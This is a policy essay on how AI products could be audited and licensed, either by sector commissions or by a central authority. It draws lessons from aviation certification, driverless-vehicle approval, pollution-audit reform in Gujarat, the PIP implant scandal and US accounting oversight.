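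These changes address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but the engineers still depend on Boeing for their pay. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but managers could still punish an engineer through salary decisions or by ranking them low when jobs were at risk.

The FAA has been more cautious about letting Boeing certify finished aircraft. It took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing staff began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA restored Boeing's full authority for both models in July 2026, after an eight-month review of production and quality.

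Alternating weeks with company staff is a good way for a regulator to return delegated inspections to a company. If government inspectors find 12 faults per aircraft in their weeks and company staff find 5 in theirs, the regulator has a reason to investigate before delegating the remaining inspections. An AI commission could make the same comparison with an accredited laboratory by randomly assigning similar products to its own staff and to the laboratory.

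On 20 October 2026 the FAA also approved the largest model, the 737 MAX 10. Boeing (2026) lists nearly 1,000 test flights and an improved system for measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. The approval starts deadlines for safety upgrades on MAX aircraft registered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). Congress set these deadlines in 2022, when it exempted the remaining MAX models from a new standard for cockpit alerts. When a new version of an AI tool fixes a weakness that older versions still have, a licensing authority could likewise have its approval start a deadline for fixing the older versions.

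### Machine learning in European aviation

MCAS was conventional software, whose behaviour engineers can trace to written requirements. The behaviour of machine learning systems is much harder to trace because it depends on the training data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) therefore asks for evidence about how a developer selected and labelled the data, how the model copes with unusual conditions, and how anyone will notice if its performance declines.

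EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 only processes information, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention. The detailed rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add them to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA says its June 2026 draft guidance extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

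Under EASA's approach to software tools, a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the evidence for the tool should match the risk. This test would be useful in other fields. A commission for medicine, for example, could use it to decide which products need a full audit, although a radiologist who has already seen what the tool flagged may not be an independent check.

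### Type approval for driverless vehicles in Europe

A manufacturer of driverless vehicles in the European Union needs approval from a national authority before sale. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and the process separates examination from approval in much the way that a sector audit commission would:

1. **Application.** The manufacturer describes the vehicle and the conditions in which it can drive itself, such as mapped city streets below 50 km/h without snow. It can keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises but must open it to inspectors.
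2. **Examination.** A technical service, which is a testing body that the authority has designated, assesses the manufacturer's safety argument, carries out or witnesses tests, and reports to the authority.
3. **Decision.** The national authority grants or refuses the approval and attaches the safety assessment to the certificate.

The technical service is often a private company that the manufacturer pays, so it is less independent than a public commission would be. But the authority chooses the combinations of speed, obstacles and road layout, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for specific tests in advance. The tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. Simulations can add evidence but cannot replace these physical tests.

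The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the people and procedures that find risks, handle incidents and control software changes. A company that passes gets a certificate for up to three years. If auditors later find major failings that the company does not address immediately, the authority must withdraw the certificate, which also puts the approval of the company's vehicles in doubt. This is a good way to connect an audit of a firm to the licence for its product. For example, if the X-ray company stopped investigating complaints, the authority could reconsider the tool's licence before anyone had proved that the tool was getting worse.

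National governments can still decide where such vehicles may operate. The EU has also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of vehicle. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Capping registrations is a simple form of staged authorisation that limits the harm from a fault shared by every vehicle of the same type.

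### How a safety case works

No authority can test every situation that a vehicle will meet. The manufacturer therefore has to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case divides that broad claim into narrower ones that auditors can check.

Suppose a company claims that its self-driving taxi will stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. In this invented example, the company argues that the taxi slows to 25 km/h beside parked vehicles and starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the child appears. The taxi travels about 2 metres before braking and another 3.5 metres while braking hard, so it can stop for any child who appears at least 5.5 metres ahead. Track tests with a dummy support these figures. An auditor might then ask about wet cobbles. If they halve the braking force, the taxi needs about 9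 metres to stop, and the company has to slow it down further or keep it off those streets.

Boeing's reasoning about MCAS had a similar structure and rested partly on the assumption that the pilot would respond in 4 seconds. A good auditor would have asked for evidence of this, but the most relevant evidence was a simulator result that Boeing had not disclosed. The value of a safety case therefore depends on how much of the company's evidence the auditor can see.

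Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. A commission could guard against this by assigning one team of auditors to argue that the product is dangerous.

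Statistics from real driving help, but rare accidents take a long time to measure. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer. The robotaxi company Waymo had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles, according to figures in the British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). That is strong evidence about serious injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, since a fleet exactly as deadly as the human drivers in the example would have a 57 per cent chance of causing none over that distance. The figures also cover only one company, in American cities.

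Near misses accumulate faster than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This distance is therefore a promising warning sign, though a measure that recognises individual crashes may not predict which fleet will have more of them.

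### The UN regulation and Britain's new regime

The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved common rules for automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass marks. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

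The forum adopted the rules under two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, but those that voted under the 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, do not have to. The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. There are 62 parties, so 13 objections by the end of January 2027 would stop it.

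Regulators are already discussing amendments. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising a pedestrian to turning the wheel. After a crash, investigators may struggle to reproduce or explain such a model's mistake. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. That would save a lot of work. But MCAS became dangerous through an update that some of the FAA's engineers didn't know about, so auditors would still need to see what each update changes.

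Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle that has type approval will also need authorisation before it can drive itself on British roads. The government can later vary, suspend or withdraw that authorisation. It can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft statement closed on 9 September 2026, and the full system is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

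The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because drivers are sometimes tired or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it was too low for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard they could measure. The government proposes to judge vehicles on behaviour such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and British officials have already adapted the assessment that driving examiners use for people.

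Companies can already use one part of the Act. Since 15 May 2026 they have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve nevertheless launched London's first robotaxi service in September under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. Companies may prefer a familiar licence with tighter limits to a new one, at least at first.

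### American self-certification and the Cruise suspension

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and can sell them without government approval of the design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later test the cars, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but don't include a driving test for software. The agency's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until July 2027 on an update that may cover safety cases.

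States decide whether driverless vehicles can use their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials.

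On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

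The DMV said the vehicles were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the dragging at their first meeting, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The poor connection is a weak excuse, because a regulator that depends on a company's account of an accident needs to hear the worst part first.

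The case shows that suspending a permit can be a fast and powerful sanction, even where nobody has approved the vehicle's design. Officials could act without proving a defect in every car, which might have taken months. But the suspension came after a serious injury, and the DMV needed the company's own video to understand what had happened.

### Fields without crashes

A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often an insurance claim, but a wrongly rejected job applicant may never know that software was involved. A commission for recruitment therefore can't rely on reports of harm to identify bad tools.

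Audits of recruitment tools can still borrow several methods from transport. Companies should have to disclose changes that make a tool more powerful, and auditors should choose the test conditions. Auditors can test the tools with invented CVs, much as vehicle testers use dummy pedestrians. The tools should also record each application, its score and the software version, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision as they would a collision.

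The comparison with a careful human is harder to apply in other sectors, such as hiring. Driving examiners broadly agree on what good driving looks like, and crash figures can show whether they are right. Hiring managers have no such exam, and their past decisions may be unfair, so a tool that copied them perfectly would seem accurate while repeating the unfairness.

A recruitment board could create some of the missing evidence. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 applicants and the board requires employers to interview 50 of them, chosen at random, without telling the interviewers what the tool decided. If the interviewers find 10 of the 50 suitable, then by their standards probably between 11 and 33 per cent of the tool's rejections are wrong. But interviewers can be prejudiced too. To check their judgments, the board would need some employers to hire people the tool had rejected and follow their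 work for a year or more.

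## What keeps auditors honest?

Auditors who examine a recruitment tool can be as biased as hiring managers, particularly if the company that sells the tool chooses them and pays their fees. Suppose an auditor earns $50,000 a year from each of 20 AI companies. If it fails one company's product, it may lose that client, and the other 19 may look for a more lenient auditor. It can avoid these losses without lying outright by testing fewer cases, accepting a weak explanation or describing a serious fault as a minor one.

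*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in other industries for lessons about AI. Car owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car, and stations with more services to sell passed more cars that broke emissions limits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. These studies describe existing markets, but an experiment in India tested whether changing the market would make auditors more honest.

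### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state pollution control board. Most of these plants hired a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in waste water and smoke. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

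Working with the board, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new arrangement at 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, they randomly put 233 plants under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
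2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

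The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

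Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut this by 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations under the new one. This is perhaps the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that how auditors are hired and checked matters more than finding unusually honest people.

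About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few very high readings influence the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

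Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits apparently changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them, so an AI licensing authority that ignores reports of moderate faults in products should not expect companies to fix them.

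The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonuses helped, because reported pollution jumped in the new group just as they began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still make up the readings. Re-checks alone do little if plants keep choosing their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

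J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to pick the auditor so that officials can't. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits assigned by the project's owner. If that clause lets owners choose their auditors, the old conflict of interest will return.

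### Re-checking a judgement

Some AI tests are even easier to repeat than a pollution reading. The commission for medicine could run the same version of the X-ray tool on the same 2,000 images and should get the same misses, whereas the smoke from a factory varies from day to day. But auditors also make judgements, such as whether the company takes complaints seriously or whether a cluster of misses reveals a real weakness, and honest auditors may disagree about these. In one study cited by Raji and colleagues, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made such inspections more consistent in a randomised trial.

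A bonus for matching the second opinion would therefore be risky for AI audits, because auditors could earn it by guessing what the re-checker wants to hear. It would be better to look at which side is more lenient when they disagree. Suppose a second team reviews 40 of a laboratory's audits and disagrees with 16 of them. If both teams are honest and equally strict, each should be more lenient in about half of those 16 cases. The laboratory would be more lenient in 14 or more of them only about once in 500 such reviews, so the commission should investigate if that happens.

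Random assignment also needs enough auditors. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on dozens of firms, but a new AI commission might find only three competent laboratories, and a company would then have a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient. AI auditors may also need months to understand a company's data and software. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be preferable in complex fields such as financial auditing. Longer assignments would let auditors build up knowledge, but evidence from supplier audits suggests that auditors also become more lenient as they get to know a company. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with random re-checks throughout, seems a sensible compromise.

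### The PIP breast implants

Even an honest auditor can fail by examining the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that were filled with cheap industrial silicone and ruptured more often than others. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received PIP implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

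To sell implants in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an assessor that a government has designated to check products before sale. Manufacturers could choose their own notified body, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV certified PIP's quality management system and its design file, according to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. But PIP was not using the gel described in the approved design.

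The courts disagreed about how much of this was TÜV's fault. In the criminal case against PIP's executives, France's highest court recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud (Citeline, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*). In a civil case in 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent and that about 2,700 women were due compensation (DW, *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants*, 2021). These rulings are compatible, since a careless inspector is easier to deceive. But other French appeal courts reached very different decisions that year, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

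The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general legal duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The law firm Bristows explains that they did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might break the rules. This is a weak safeguard against fraud, because a notified body might never see such evidence unless it looked. Purchase records, for instance, might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

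Mezher (2017) reports in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules. The new regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices.

An AI company could commit a similar fraud by sending the commission a carefully built version of its X-ray tool and selling hospitals a cheaper one. An auditor can easily check for this by visiting a hospital without warning, copying the installed software and comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the software's files, and even a small change to the files produces a different code.

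The threat of lawsuits also gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it works slowly. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes a ruling awarding 13 women an average of 16,555 euros each, 13 years after the scandal broke. An auditor worried about keeping a client this year may not think that far ahead.

### An overseer for company auditors

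The American energy company Enron overstated its profits by about $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the main conflict of interest remains.

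Raji and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the inspections helped. One found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. The other found that inspections improved quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Neither study was an experiment like the one in Gujarat. For example, countries that keep American inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits. In AI, the departure of weaker auditors could also do harm as well as good, because a commission with only four laboratories would lose half of them if two gave up.

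When PCAOB inspectors find defects in an audit firm's work, the board keeps the defects confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, but in medicine it could leave hospitals unknowingly relying on a poor audit for a year. An AI commission could use the same incentive for minor defects but immediately publish any that might endanger patients.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires audit firms to rotate the lead partner on each audit. The evidence that rotation helps is mixed. One study found few benefits overall, but it also found that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice errors the old ones missed.

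### Who else should be allowed to look?

Two audits of hiring software show how limited voluntary audits can be without an overseer. Raji and colleagues report that Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tools, helped frame the questions for its own audit. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. A job applicant could learn very little from either audit, even if the auditors were honest about everything they saw.

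Raji and colleagues also compared ten kinds of third-party audit in the United States, from organic food to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited organisation chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited. In the other four, a public agency does the audit. Under Gujarat's reform, the regulator chooses private auditors, and a commission that appoints laboratories would do the same, but none of the ten works this way. This arrangement is promising, but there is much less experience with it than with the other two.

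The paper recommends that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. It also calls for an oversight board to discipline auditors, a register of audit reports with public summaries, and a national system for reporting harm from AI. A sector audit commission could do most of this for its own field.

A commission would be less likely to supply the paper's other main ingredient, scrutiny by journalists, campaigners and academics whom nobody appointed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them only after outside researchers had exposed large gaps, and it then found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The agency's testers had overlooked the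 question even though they did not depend on the companies for their fees. A commission should therefore let qualified outsiders apply to test licensed products, with legal protection if they follow rules on privacy and trade secrets.

### Boards that set audit standards

It is hard to prove that an auditor was lenient if nobody has agreed what a proper audit involves. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to write and revise standards for AI audits, much as accounting boards issue guidance when new questions arise. The commission that legislators dropped from California's SB 813 would have had a similar job.

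The main argument for a permanent board is that AI tests go out of date. A new model may have abilities that the old tests don't cover, and people find new uses for existing models. Test questions can also leak. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which made the company's results harder to trust even if it never trained on that material. Pollution auditors don't have this problem, because seeing past readings doesn't help a factory make its waste water cleaner.

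Some of the proposal's specific ideas would help a commission immediately. Auditors should report a serious fault even if the company fixes it before the audit ends. Otherwise a company can submit careless work, let the auditors find the mistakes, and finish with a clean report. Any confidentiality agreement between an auditor and a company should be public, so readers know what the auditor could not say. The board would also write different standards for different uses, with stricter ones for software that designs dental implants than for software that designs car parts.

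Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and structure to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and others, and acknowledge that a board would not by itself solve regulatory capture. Companies know a lot about how their systems fail, so a board without them would write worse standards. But they could argue for tests that their own products already pass. One answer is to let companies comment on the general method but keep them away from the test cases.

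### Capture of a commission or of a central authority

A small sector commission may be easier for an industry to capture than a single central authority. The commission's auditors would meet the same few companies every year, depend on them for information and perhaps hope to work for them later. A central authority would deal with hospitals, banks and car makers, whose interests often conflict, and could move staff between fields before they grew too friendly with the companies they audit. But a captured central authority would do more damage, and the biggest AI companies, which sell to every field, would have good reason to focus their lobbying on the one body that could block all their products.

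There is little direct evidence on which risk is greater, but invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each of ten commissions has a 20 per cent chance of being captured over a decade, and a central authority covering all ten fields has a 10 per cent chance. On average, capture would affect two fields under the commissions and one under the central authority. If the commissions' risks are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one would be captured, but about a 1 in 10 million chance that all ten would be. Under the central authority, the chance that every field would be affected is 1 in 10.

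The commissions' risks of capture would not be fully independent, because the same AI companies might lobby all ten and the same government might appoint all their members. Still, separate commissions make capture easier to notice. If the finance commission found serious faults in a third of products and the medical commission found them in 2 per cent, somebody would probably ask why, although medical products might be better.

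A central authority needs protection from politicians as well as companies, because a single friendly appointment could weaken audits everywhere. Under the rules of India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, for example, a government official's report is final if it conflicts with an auditor's. This is useful when a company has bought the auditor, but harmful when it has influenced the official. Splitting the power of appointment and publishing auditors' findings before officials can change them would both help. People harmed by AI systems should also have a say in the standards, as Manheim and colleagues recommend for their board.

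A sector commission's most important safeguards are those that keep auditors from growing too close to the companies they audit. Staff could wait two years before taking a job with a company they had audited, and auditors could switch to a different company every three years. The commissions could also check one another's work. Each year, engineers from the finance commission might repeat a random fifth of the medical commission's tests, with advice from a radiologist from another country. The engineers would know less about medicine than the original auditors, but they would have no reason to hope for a job at the companies whose products they were testing.

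## How would separate commissions differ from a single central authority?

If engineers from the finance commission can usefully repeat the medical commission's tests, there may be little reason to keep the two commissions separate. A central authority would employ the auditors in every field and also grant the licences.

Separate commissions would divide the auditing among several bodies, but they could all report to one licensing authority. The two designs therefore differ mostly in who does the auditing, and less in who makes the final licensing decision.

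### Calo, Scherer and Tutt

Much of the case for a central body came from American legal scholars writing between 2014 and 2017. Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), by University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo, opens with complaints from Toyota drivers that their cars sped up without warning, sometimes fatally. The federal road safety agency found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but it lacked the expertise to rule out a software fault. It asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011.

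Calo thought regulators could not keep borrowing engineers from the space programme. Regulators were also making avoidable mistakes. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, for example, defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to replace the definition. Calo's commission would have been a small group of engineers and lawyers who advised other agencies, legislatures and courts on robots and AI. It would not have written rules or granted licences, at least at first.

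Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* used the history of other bureaucracies to question whether Calo's good intentions were enough. This concern has some merit, because Calo himself wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could one day regulate the technology in earnest.

Two years later, Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Legal liability would create the pressure to get a certificate. If a certified X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung, the patient would have to prove negligence. If the tool had no certificate, the patient could win without proving negligence and collect the whole sum from any company that had developed, sold or operated it. A hospital could end up paying for the developer's mistake and then have to sue the developer to recover the money. Many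 hospitals would probably refuse to buy uncertified tools, so the certificate might work almost like a licence.

Scherer acknowledged that staffing is the weak point of any expert agency. The dominant methods in AI research had changed repeatedly over six decades, so people hired for their knowledge of one generation of systems might struggle with the next. The few people who understand a young technology can also earn far more in industry than at an agency.

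*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes a federal agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective. For example, the agency might require the developer of a self-driving system to show that it is as safe per mile as a typical vehicle in 2012, and then approve it only for highways.

Tutt considered leaving the regulation of algorithms to existing agencies, with the road safety agency overseeing cars and the aviation agency overseeing drones, but rejected the idea for several reasons. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two agencies could treat it differently. Agencies would not readily share what they learned. One agency could pool scarce talent better than ten. Each existing agency would also oversee only a small share of the algorithms, so it would have little motivation to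 become good at regulating them.

Tutt conceded that a central agency would be useful even if other agencies kept the main responsibility for their own technologies, and that an industry would find two agencies harder to capture than one. But Tutt also wanted the central agency to have "ultimate authority" over the safety of algorithms in every product. These positions would conflict if the aviation agency wanted to approve a drone and the central agency did not.

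The FDA is also a slightly odd model for a single central authority. It covers a wide range of products, but it doesn't approve aircraft or supervise lenders. Its history is evidence for requiring approval before sale, but not that one agency can handle approval in every field.

Scherer and Tutt both favoured an agency with some independence from politicians, but American law has since made that much harder to arrange. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended a ninety-year settlement under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Federal sector commissions would probably have the same problem as a single authority, because the president could dismiss the members of every commission, though doing so would attract more attention than dismissing the members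 of one body. Other countries, and perhaps American states, can still protect commissioners from dismissal without a stated cause.

### What companies and others told the NTIA

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for advice on how to hold AI developers to account. It received more than 1,400 comments, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), and published its report in March 2024.

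Several organisations preferred existing regulators. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wanted to rely on them and equip them for AI. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, wanted flexible principles for managing risks from outside suppliers' AI, with each sector's regulator adding specific requirements where necessary. Johnson & Johnson, the health care company, asked for rules that depend on context and use. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young doubted that uniform requirements would be practical even within one sector.

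The case for these regulators is mostly practical. They already have legal powers, inspectors and years of records about the firms they supervise, whereas a new authority would spend its first years hiring people and defending its powers in court. A bank examiner who finds a bad lending model can also look at the bank's capital and the complaints against it, which an AI authority might never see.

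Others wanted a new government body or post. Microsoft called for a regulator to license foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build applications on. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, suggested an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, saw value in a distinct government body. Microsoft's proposal is compatible with MITRE's, since one body could license the underlying models while existing regulators dealt with their uses.

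Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement. Sector regulators, the spokes, would oversee the use of AI in their own fields, and a central hub such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would give them common guidance. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a stronger hub, which would write baseline safety regulations for all AI systems and lend its experts to other agencies.

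Google also opposed a "Department of A.I." *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the institute's support for that position. R Street complained that would-be regulators treat new AI tools as guilty until proven innocent and want to require costly certification before sale. This is an objection to licensing in general, so dividing the auditors among ten commissions would not address it.

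NTIA leaned towards combining sector regulators with a body that works across sectors. It accepted that risks in health, finance or transport often require specialist knowledge, but noted that some sector regulators lack the expertise to define and apply suitable measures for AI. The cross-sector body could give them technical and legal support. This would suit an approach that one commenter called "baseline plus", in which every AI system meets a minimum standard and riskier ones have extra obligations.

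The report gives examples of each opinion without counting how many people held it, so it shows the range of views but not which was most popular. Many commenters also had money at stake. A large AI company may sincerely prefer a particular structure while also knowing that it would face lighter supervision under it.

### Who understands hospitals, and who understands models?

Tutt's argument about talent is probably the best one for a central authority. Suppose a country can recruit 60 engineers who can examine the inside of a trained model. A central authority could send 15 of them to investigate a suspicious X-ray tool this month and a lending model the next. If the engineers were divided evenly among ten commissions, each would have only six. And if only five people in the country were expert in finding hidden faults in speech recognition, at least half the commissions would have no such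 expert.

One advantage of a sector commission is that its auditors know the field. Auditors who have worked in hospitals know that an AI tool may infer a diagnosis from a drain already in the patient's chest, or may fail because the night shift ignores its alarms. An excellent engineer might never ask about either. A central authority could hire radiologists, but it would also need loan officers, pilots and occupational psychologists, and each group would be a small minority in an organisation run mainly by software specialists. If the authority set up a strong department for each field, it would recreate most of the commissions within a single organisation.

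Toyota's case shows the limits of borrowed experts. NASA's engineers knew a great deal about complex software, and the transport secretary announced that electronics had not caused the sudden acceleration. But in 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software specialist testified to defects in the code that controlled the throttle. The jury may have been wrong, but an agency with its own software engineers could have kept investigating as new evidence appeared, instead of relying on a single outside review.

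It is easier to lend an engineer to a medical commission for three months than to teach a group of engineers how hospitals work. This is a reason to have auditors from each sector design the tests and judge the results, and to use a shared pool of engineers for the most technical examinations. The advantage of pooling should shrink over time if more engineers learn to audit AI.

### Would the same rules produce the same decisions?

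Separate commissions might define even basic terms differently, such as what counts as a major software update. A company that sells a fraud detector to banks and insurers could reasonably complain if one commission passed the detector and another failed it on the same evidence. A central authority could use one manual, one training course and one panel to settle disagreements.

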